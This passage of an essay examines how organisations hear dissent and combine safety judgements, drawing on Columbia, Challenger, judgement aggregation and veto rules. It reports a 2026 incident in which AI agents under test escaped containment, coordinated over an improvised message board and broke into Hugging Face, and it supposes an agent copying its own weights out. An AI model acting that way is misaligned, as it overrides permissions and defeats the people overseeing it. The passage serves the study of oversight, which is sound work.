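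Interviewees could give more than one reason for staying silent. About 30% feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, and 25% thought speaking up would make no difference. Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, came fourth at 22.5%, and 20% didn't want to get someone else into trouble.

A company that promises not to punish people who speak up would remove only some of the reasons employees keep quiet. The promise does nothing for an employee who thinks the boss won't listen, and not much for one who dreads being known as the office pessimist. An employee whose threat model differs from the boss's probably has more of these reasons to keep quiet than most. If the boss thinks safety means preventing misuse, an employee who keeps raising the theft of model weights may seem to be wasting everyone's time.

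About three-quarters of the people who had kept quiet said colleagues knew about the same problem and also felt unable to raise it. A manager could easily mistake their silence for agreement.

The study was small and relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit. The interviews covered work in general, including complaints about pay and colleagues' competence, so most of the concerns had nothing to do with physical danger. One occasion was also enough for a person to be counted in the 85%, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of staff would hide a serious hazard. The study is better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do so when lives are at stake.

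### The pictures of Columbia's wing

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day, but the film wasn't clear enough to show whether the foam had damaged the wing. The foam had made a hole in the wing's front edge. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the wing, and the crew of seven died.

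The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that staff had made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. Bob Page, who led the film analysts, made the first on 17 January. Bob White, a manager at one of NASA's contractors, made another on 21 January. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, e-mailed the same day to ask whether NASA could "beg" for help from outside agencies.

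By 22 January Defense Department staff had started to look into the request for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, then had it withdrawn. She had tried to find out who needed the pictures and found nobody, but she hadn't asked the engineers assessing the damage. Rocha's request had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, which led managers to see the pictures as useful to the engineers rather than necessary for the flight.

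The managers also had a different idea of what foam could do. Foam had come off on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, but all of those shuttles had landed safely, and workers had repaired the damage before the next launch. Managers had come to regard foam as a "turnaround" matter, meaning maintenance between flights, so they wanted to know how much repair work this strike would cause, while Rocha's team wanted to know whether the wing would survive the return to Earth. Because both groups used the word "damage", they could talk for days without noticing that they were concerned about different things.

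Ham took the foam problem seriously enough to call NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier loss of foam "lousy" in an e-mail during the mission. But Ham also doubted that anyone could do much about the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, so pictures of it would have seemed to have little value. After the accident, the board judged that if NASA had discovered the damage early, launching another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible, and an improvised repair would have been riskier. Nobody had worked through those options when Ham had the request for pictures withdrawn.

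To get pictures, the engineers had to show that they needed them, which was hard to do without pictures. They used a computer model that NASA had checked only against much smaller pieces of debris. On one slide of their 24 January briefing, they wrote that the strike was "significantly outside of test database". Further down, they gave the foam's possible volume as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the test, which would make it about 640 times as large as anything in the data. But the slide's title was about how "conservative" the test results were, which sounds reassuring. Edward Tufte, a specialist in data presentation whose critique appears in the board's report, counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on that slide, with very different meanings.

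A manager then summarised the briefing aloud for Ham's team but left out most of the uncertainty. Ham repeated to the room that the strike didn't threaten the flight, though it might mean some turnaround work.

Rocha had already drafted a much stronger protest after learning that managers wouldn't ask for pictures. In an e-mail, Rocha called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and quoted the NASA safety posters that said "If it's not safe, say so." Rocha printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators that this was to avoid going over the bosses' heads.

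The accident makes Rocha's fears look more certain than they were. In their own briefing, the engineers had not called the strike a threat to the flight, so a manager who read all of it might still have decided against pictures. The stronger criticism of the managers is that they turned down an easy way to find out whether the strike was a threat.

### How OpenAI handled its early alerts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give the dates.

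| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | OpenAI records no decision |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
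| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | They rebuilt the service, removed the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to connect the agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened on 11–13 July | They stopped the test |

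Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, but they were different failures. The team in May and the responders in June both saw the message board. OpenAI writes that in early July, however, neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different from what we know now". Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

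Differing threat models may explain this. The repairs in July made sense if the problem was a set of security holes. A reviewer who worried about misalignment would have asked why agents with separate tasks were helping each other, and would have expected them to look for another way to do it once the holes were closed. The agents found one within days. In its plan for avoiding a repeat, OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which lends this explanation some support.

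But OpenAI's report describes staff who missed the significance of what they saw, and it doesn't mention anyone who argued in June that the test should stop and lost the argument. The idea that people had different threat models is therefore an inference. The on-call staff may have been busy, or may have had no rule telling them whom to inform. Haste may also have played a part. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives had told two employees who warned about security that tests needed to move quickly.

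Published evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains no reasoning from its employees. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research might have supplied some, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and the advice in June. Outsiders also don't know how many similar alerts had come to nothing, which would help them judge whether the June advice was reasonable at the time.

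Besides pausing some of its work, OpenAI has changed what happens after an alert. It is writing rules on which behaviours staff must report upwards and who may stop a test. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring raises a severe alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a real improvement on June, when the test carried on. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

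It is less clear whether the new rule would have worked on 27 June. The responders that day correctly traced the activity to its source but still advised against stopping. Someone who thinks messages between agents are odd but harmless could see the same alert today and mark it as false within 30 minutes. The rule will work better if the people on call have agreed beforehand on what counts as a real alert, which depends on their threat models.

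### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company used to let them raise concerns and disagree openly, and encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They say that the firings, and how people inside and outside the company talked about them, have made former colleagues afraid to do either. If last month's normal conduct can now get someone fired, they argue, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also deny leaking information to a news site about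 a model design that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). An internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR states: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

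The three describe more specific reasons. Korbak says OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports the company's reply that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

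Outsiders can't tell who is right. Privacy might explain why OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, but it wouldn't explain why Korbak got nothing in writing. The three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal.

If employees believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, some will talk to METR less, even if the real reason was something else. So far the evidence for this chilling effect is the word of three former employees. The effect is plausible, because many interviewees in the 2003 study kept quiet for fear of what would happen to them. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, so many of them had recently been willing to disagree in public. A confidential survey of the remaining staff would be better evidence than either side's statements.

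The two sides may also have different threat models, although neither has described the dispute that way. Someone who worries mainly about theft and leaks will see a researcher who discusses internal details with outsiders as a hazard, while someone who worries mainly about misalignment will see those conversations as a safeguard, because outsiders may catch what the company has missed. With a written rule on what staff may share, and with whom, both kinds of employee would at least know what is allowed. The letter recommended such a rule, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

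## How separate judgements are combined into one decision

Even if every warning reaches the right person intact, someone still has to combine several opinions into one decision. Teams often average everyone's estimates or go round the table for a vote out of habit, and the method can change the outcome.

Suppose the company will stop the AI agent's release if any threat has more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm in the first year. Each of the three reviewers gives 12% to the threat they fear most and 1% to each of the others. A manager averages the three estimates for misuse, (12 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, and gets about 4.7%. The averages for misalignment and theft are the same, so every threat is below 5% and the agent passes.

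Yet each reviewer thinks the agent is far too dangerous. If the threats are independent, each reviewer's estimates imply a chance of 1 − (0.88 × 0.99 × 0.99), or nearly 14%, that at least one of them happens. The reviewers all arrive at the same total, although they disagree about which threat is most likely. Other rules for combining the same estimates lead to different decisions.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
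|---|---|---|
| Average the estimates for each threat | 4.7% for each | Release |
| Vote on whether each threat exceeds 5% | 2 to 1 say no, three times | Release |
| Use the highest estimate for each threat | 12% for each | Stop |
| Average the reviewers' totals | 13.8% | Stop |

Like the engineer who rated five kinds of data damage one by one, the manager never looked at the total. That is more of a problem here than the averaging, because the three averages would still have combined to about 13%. To keep the total below 5%, the company would need a limit of about 1.7% per threat, and a lower one if it added a fourth threat.

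Setting a separate limit for each threat can still be useful, because some threats would do much more damage than others, but it makes the total risk harder to see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests, rates the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, and misaligned models, and concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low". It gives these ratings in words, so readers can't add them up.

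Whether to average the estimates depends on why they differ. Averaging works well when people have looked at the same evidence and made different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel, but it works badly when one person knows something the others don't. If the theft reviewer has spent a month trying to break into the servers, and the other two wrote 1% because they hadn't heard of any problem, averaging cuts the only informed estimate by more than half. The manager could find this out by asking the other two why they wrote 1%.

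### Voting on connected questions

Yes-or-no votes have a similar problem. Suppose the reviewers vote on whether misuse exceeds the 5% limit, and only the misuse reviewer says yes. The votes on misalignment and theft also go 2 to 1 against. If the reviewers then vote on whether at least one of the three threats exceeds the limit, all three say yes, because each voted yes on a different threat. The team has now decided that no single threat exceeds the limit and also that at least one does, even though each reviewer's answers are consistent.

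Judgement aggregation is the study of how groups can combine their members' judgements on connected questions into one set of answers. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found a problem with this in courts. Two of three judges can agree that a contract was valid, and two can agree that the defendant broke it, while only one judge believes both and would rule against the defendant. The court's decision then depends on whether the judges vote on the two questions separately or only on the result.

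Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no cleverer way of voting can always avoid this. A team might want a procedure that

- works for any consistent opinions its members bring,
- counts every member equally,
- settles every question in the same way, looking only at the members' answers to that question, and
- always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

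No procedure can do all four when the questions include two separate claims and a third that combines them, such as "both are true".

A team therefore has to give something up. It can stop counting everyone equally and let each specialist decide about the threat they know best, which stops the release. It can vote only on the separate threats and derive the final decision from those votes, which means the agent ships. It can vote only on the final question, which means the agent doesn't ship. Or it can leave some questions open, but if the launch is already scheduled, an open question probably won't delay it. Whoever decides which question the team votes on may have considerable control over the outcome, perhaps without realising it.

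The theorem shows that contradictions are possible but not how often they happen. They should be rare on a team whose members share a threat model, since those who object will mostly object to the same thing. In the example, each member objects to a different thing, which is more likely when members have different threat models.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Many reviews end in a single decision about whether a proposal should go ahead, so the team needs to decide how many objections are enough to stop it.

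Suppose the agent poses a danger that falls within one reviewer's specialism. That reviewer flags it with probability 0.9, and each of the others, who are looking for different dangers, flags it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that each reviewer wrongly flags a safe agent with probability 0.1, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
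|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Two (a majority) | 17% | 3% |
| One (a veto) | 92% | 27% |

A majority vote to stop the dangerous system usually requires the specialist and at least one colleague to flag it. The probability of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²), or 17.1%, and there is another 0.1% chance that the other two flag it without the specialist. If any reviewer can veto the system, the team misses the danger only if all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%.

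Majority voting does badly here because the reviewers are good at seeing different things. When a company hires three specialists to cover three threats, counting their votes equally wastes much of their expertise. Majority voting would work very well if all three could spot this danger with probability 0.9, because it would then stop 97% of dangerous systems and still only 3% of safe ones.

But the veto stops more than a quarter of safe systems, and whether that is worth it depends on how common dangerous systems are. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, the veto is the better rule only when missing a dangerous system is at least 32 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If 1 in 10 is dangerous, missing one need only be about three times as bad. People who disagree about how likely the danger is will therefore tend to disagree about the voting rule too.

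False alarms can also weaken a veto over time. If 1 system in 100 were dangerous, about 29 of every 30 vetoes would be mistakes, and after a dozen mistaken vetoes, colleagues might start trying to bypass the next one.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares organisations in which any one evaluator can approve a project with organisations in which every evaluator has to approve it. If each of two evaluators independently approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, the first type of organisation accepts it with probability 2*p* − *p*² and the second with probability *p*². When *p* is 0.8, that is 96% against 64%. The first type accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so which type is better depends on the mix of projects and how serious each kind of mistake is. A safety review in which everyone has a veto is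 the second type.

Both the table and the comparison by Sah and Stiglitz assume that people make their mistakes independently. But reviewers often read the same test report, which makes their errors correlated. Suppose 30% of dangerous systems behave well in the one test that all three reviewers rely on, so nobody flags them. The veto then stops 64% of dangerous systems instead of 92%, and adding ten more reviewers who read the same report could never raise that above 70%. Correlation also affects false alarms. If misleading results in the report make all three reviewers flag the same 10% of safe systems, every rule in the table stops that 10%, and the majority vote loses its main advantage.

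People may also vote differently when they know the rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries. If a conviction requires all twelve jurors, one juror's vote matters only when the other eleven want to convict, and a juror who reasons this way may defer to them, concluding that they must know something. A reviewer with a veto might similarly keep quiet, reasoning that an objection matters only if the other two reviewers saw nothing wrong, and so is perhaps mistaken. On a team of specialists this is usually bad reasoning, because the other two probably weren't looking for the same problem.

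A company can make a veto block fewer safe systems by letting one objection trigger another test instead of stopping the release. If the test confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms, the team stops 83% of dangerous systems and about 3% of safe ones. A majority vote stops the same share of safe systems, but this method catches almost five times as many dangerous ones. It works only if the new test doesn't share the flaw that misled the reviewers.

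### Who has to prove what

Many safety decisions depend on the burden of proof rather than a vote. A rule, stated or unstated, determines which side must prove its case before the plan changes.

Suppose everyone at a launch review agrees that a part has a 10% chance of failing. If the engineers have to show that the launch is safe, meaning the chance of failure is below 1%, the launch is off. If objectors have to show that it is unsafe, meaning the part is more likely than not to fail, the launch goes ahead. The two rules produce opposite decisions for any agreed estimate between 1% and 50%.

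Few teams write such a rule down, and people may find out which one applies only when they try to stop something.

### The Challenger teleconference

NASA planned to launch Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's boosters, heard the forecast and worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. Cold rubber is stiff, and a stiff ring might not move quickly enough to close the gap that opened in the joint at ignition. On the evening of 27 January, 34 people at Thiokol, at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida joined a teleconference to discuss the risk.

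Two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, made most of the case. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the temperature on the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, when hot gas had blown past the first ring in a joint and left black soot behind it. The engineers expected about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

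Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, challenged the reasoning by asking how Thiokol knew that cold was to blame, since gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was far worse, but he couldn't quantify the effect of temperature. Mulloy also objected to a new launch rule on the night before a launch, saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, another senior Marshall manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

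Hardy had in effect confirmed that Thiokol held a veto, so the decision now depended on how Thiokol would use it. Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly laid out photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw the managers weren't responding. Mason then polled the four managers, including himself, but none of the engineers. Lund hesitated, and Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers voted 4–0 to launch.

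Kilminster went back on the line and read out the new recommendation. He acknowledged that cold O-rings would take longer to seal but said the evidence was inconclusive. He added that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far (the "safety factor" that Feynman later criticized) and that each joint had a second ring as a backup. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Wilbur Riehl, an engineer at Marshall, had written a note asking a colleague whether he had ever expected Marshall to want to fly when Thiokol didn't. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it. The next morning hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

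Boisjoly later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. He said this was the reverse of a normal review, where a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund similarly testified that they had tried to prove that the boosters wouldn't work, but had failed.

They had better evidence than they realised. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched in both cold and warm weather. The commission added the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, against three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cut-off was chosen after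 seeing the data. No flight had launched at close to 29°F, so the record couldn't be used to work out the odds of disaster. Still, it would have been enough to answer Mulloy's question. If the burden of proof had been on the people who wanted to launch, they would have had to show that it was safe despite having no experience below 53°F.

### Two readings of the same night

The Rogers Commission (1986) concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The commission also found that the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the argument.

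The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the documents and interviews, and came to a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the managers didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives or break NASA's rules. The booster engineers and managers had repeatedly found O-ring damage, analysed it, and agreed that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the damage was officially normal, and NASA's engineering culture required numbers from anyone who disagreed, but Boisjoly had photographs and a strong sense that something was wrong. Mulloy's questions were rough, but people at Marshall questioned every contractor that way.

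Vaughan's account explains several things that the commission's doesn't, such as why Hardy, if he was determined to launch, would promise not to overrule Thiokol, and why engineers who had accepted earlier damage found it hard to say what had changed. It is less convincing about the half hour in Utah. The managers held the engineers to a high standard of proof and then accepted a rather weak argument for launching, based on a margin calculated from warmer flights. Mason's remark about hats is also hard to attribute to engineering culture. Vaughan could reply that everyone had already accepted the margin, so it no longer needed proof, but that would only explain how the burden of proof had shifted.

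The two readings suggest different remedies. If the commission is right, an engineer needs protection from customer pressure and a way to reach senior decision-makers. If Vaughan is right, sincere people could make the same decision without any pressure, and the time to prevent it was years earlier, when they first recorded damage as acceptable.

The disagreement mattered on either reading. If Hardy meant what he said, NASA would not have launched had Thiokol stood by its first recommendation. The managers' poll reduced the company's divided views to a single answer, and NASA's top officials did not hear even that. Nobody knows how a poll of everyone in the room would have gone, since some of the engineers there had said very little.

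### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This ability was one of the capability thresholds that Anthropic had said in advance would trigger stronger controls. The model had passed most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

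The survey asked respondents whether the model, with better tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. The company then contacted the five whose answers implied a higher risk. It reports that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The headline result was that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher.

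The company had good reason to query some of the five, because several had given inconsistent answers, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. But some of the eleven may have misread the question too, and the company didn't go back to them. Checking only one side can move the count in only one direction. Suppose 5 people in a group of 20 believe the model is good enough, but one in five on each side ticks the wrong box. One believer then says no and three sceptics say yes, making seven yeses. If the company follows up only the yeses, it corrects the three sceptics but not the believer, and counts four. Checking everyone would give the correct count of five.

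One of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR (2026), which Anthropic had asked to review its risk assessment, objected that the company had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one hadn't said.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises a more serious problem. The lowest option open to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same headline result as fifteen who thought it was zero. METR wanted an option for a chance below 1%, or a space to write in any percentage.

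METR also thought the survey's wording could have influenced the answers. Staff read in the opening line that their answers would help decide whether to rule the threshold out, and the heading above the crucial question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Staff might also feel more pressure to play down the risk in a direct conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign that anyone had put heavy pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of those conversations. It considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues.

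Self-reports of productivity may also be unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%. The mean was 152% and the median 100%, so the choice of average made a large difference.

Part of the dispute was about the threat model. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research. METR argued that AI could dangerously speed up progress well before full automation, for instance by running all the experiments while people only chose the direction. A survey about replacing researchers would not have settled this disagreement, even if it had been perfectly worded and the answers unanimous.

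METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to block publication of METR's review but let it appear without redactions.

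The decision doesn't look reckless, either. Anthropic called this its most tenuous case yet for ruling the threshold out, and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. The survey wasn't a binding vote. Specialist teams wrote an assessment, another team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made the decision. The company hadn't fixed in advance how many yes answers would stop it from ruling the threshold out. It said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" across most areas from a model that had reached the threshold.

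In April Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about the much more capable Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months' work on its tools. This time the company published the raw answers without follow-up conversations, which it suspected would have lowered the numbers. In each survey, five people gave answers that implied a higher risk. The published result went from none of 16 to five of 18 mainly because the company changed how it handled the answers.

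That survey also counted for less. Anthropic had replaced the old threshold with a higher one, which AI would meet if it could replace all of the company's researchers or roughly double the pace of progress. Anthropic's main stated reason for ruling this out was the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to staff and watching them work. It admits that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to others. One person's overall view avoids the contradictions that List and Pettit described, but outsiders can't check how that person weighed dissenting views. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes a longer staff survey about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published later that month. By that account, most staff didn't expect the model to become a full replacement, but they were almost evenly split on whether it could manage vague tasks lasting a week.

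By June, when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, its case that the model had not reached the threshold relied on daily use by staff, a trend line of test scores and unpublished measures of Anthropic's research speed. It also published examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 ordinary uses. In 41 of those uses, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. The examples let readers judge some of the evidence themselves, although Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

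Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, adds a test in which a model has to find the causes of technical faults that the company's engineers had already solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, a fixed number of the kind the February survey lacked. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below another model, Opus 5, but the company's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so somebody still had to decide how much weight to give each.

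## When disagreement ends in compromise controls

Many organisations never settle their internal disagreements. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that a company is a coalition of groups with different goals, and that it can make decisions for years without reconciling those goals. They called this the quasi-resolution of conflict. *Content and process*, Gaba and Joseph's 2023 review of the research that followed, quotes Cyert and March's claim that "except at the operational level, there is no internal consensus", meaning that people agree on what to do next without agreeing on why.

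Cyert and March thought organisations manage disagreement by letting each unit handle its own part of the problem, setting targets that every group can accept instead of searching for the best possible plan, and attending to goals one at a time. They thought spare money makes all of this easier.

### How a safety review gets by without agreement

At the company with the AI agent, the easiest way to stop the arguments is to divide the work. The misuse reviewer takes the request filter, the misalignment reviewer takes monitoring and the theft reviewer takes the servers, so none of them has to persuade the others. Gaba and Joseph describe a study of Motorola in which two units were fighting over rival technologies. Motorola separated them, and each could then concentrate on its own work.

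But separation works best when the tasks are distinct, and threats from AI often overlap. Suppose the company's engineers start using the agent to maintain the servers that hold its own weights. The theft reviewer keeps a list of every person with access, which doesn't include the agent. The misalignment reviewer monitors the agent but doesn't know which servers hold the weights. If the agent copied its weights to an outside machine, each reviewer could reasonably have thought the other was watching for it.

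Pitelis (2007) explains in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* that people set targets and try to meet them because their limited information and limited ability to calculate keep them from working out the best option. The misuse reviewer wants a filter that blocks 99% of attacks, the product manager worries about blocking honest customers, and they settle on 95%. The misalignment reviewer wants a human to read every change the agent makes to a customer's code, and gets one change in ten. Once the team meets these targets, nobody has much reason to look for improvements, even if a week's work would raise the filter's block rate to 99%.

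When a team takes turns addressing threats, nobody has to say which one is worst. The team spends a month on filters after a jailbreak makes the news, then a month on monitoring after the agent deletes a customer's files. Gaba and Joseph quote the organisational researcher Henrich Greve, who thinks this habit reduces political strife and makes decisions "easier, but possibly suboptimal". In safety work, it favours threats that cause visible incidents. A competent thief may leave no trace, so the team could take a long time to address the theft reviewer's concerns.

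Studies of ordinary companies support the idea of turn-taking, with some complications. Several found that companies reacted to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when a higher-priority goal was going well. If safety is the lower priority, it would get attention only in good times. Yet Gaba and Greve found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety records when profits were low, apparently because an accident could put a financially weak airline out of business. The order of priorities can therefore change when people think the company's survival is at stake.

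Spare resources prevent conflict because everyone can have the control they want. Cyert and March expected successful companies to have more spare resources. If a company's revenue stalls, its old arguments about threats may therefore return just as it runs short of money to settle them.

Most of this research concerns goals such as sales and costs. The three reviewers share a goal, preventing serious harm, and disagree mainly about the facts. Gaba and Joseph also count differing perceptions as a source of conflict, so the theory probably applies here, but it may not apply equally well.

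### One control, several reasons

Some compromises reduce several threats at once. Suppose the company moves the agent's weights to servers with very few outside connections. The theft reviewer approves because the weights are harder to steal, and the misalignment reviewer approves because the agent is less able to escape. The misuse reviewer approves because anyone who stole the weights could run the agent without filters. They can all fully support the control without agreeing on which of them is right.

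The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a practical step and leave their deeper reasons unresolved. Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They think it suits situations where people need to act soon and are unlikely to settle the underlying dispute in time. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example of what such agreements have made possible.

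Some people worry about AI's present harms and others about much more powerful future systems, but both groups could support limits on technology that secretly shapes what citizens see and believe. The first group would be thinking of surveillance and manipulation today, and the second of a future government that uses AI to make its own values permanent. Both could also support more caution about publishing research that criminals might use.

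Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Scientists who opposed missile defences stayed united on concrete policies and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers argued in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These three selected cases are weak evidence that unity increased influence, and they involve experts advising governments rather than colleagues reviewing a product. Still, they make it plausible that people can act together without sharing a theory.

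Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks, each of which could easily arise in a release review. One is that the agreement may be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know where their agreement ends. Suppose all three reviewers want a complete log of what the agent does, and so think they agree about logging. A hospital then asks the company to delete its logs after 24 hours. The misalignment reviewer doesn't object, because their monitoring software reads each entry within an hour. But the misuse reviewer objects strongly, because they need months of logs to connect suspicious accounts.

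An agreement may also be too vague to change anything. Stix and Maas contrast a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names safety tests people can carry out. Reviewers who agree to "monitor the agent appropriately" have postponed their argument until someone has to write the monitoring software.

For a safety team, the main drawback is that a quick agreement can end a useful conversation. If everyone accepts the log, nobody may suggest giving the agent fewer permissions, which all three might have preferred. Stix and Maas therefore treat these agreements as stopgaps and want them tied to concrete actions. A team could also write down, next to each control, which threat each person expects it to reduce and what change would make them withdraw their support. The hospital's request would then have been less surprising.

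### When each threat gets a share of the budget

A team can also compromise by dividing its money or staff among the threats. This looks fair, but it can leave every control too small to work.

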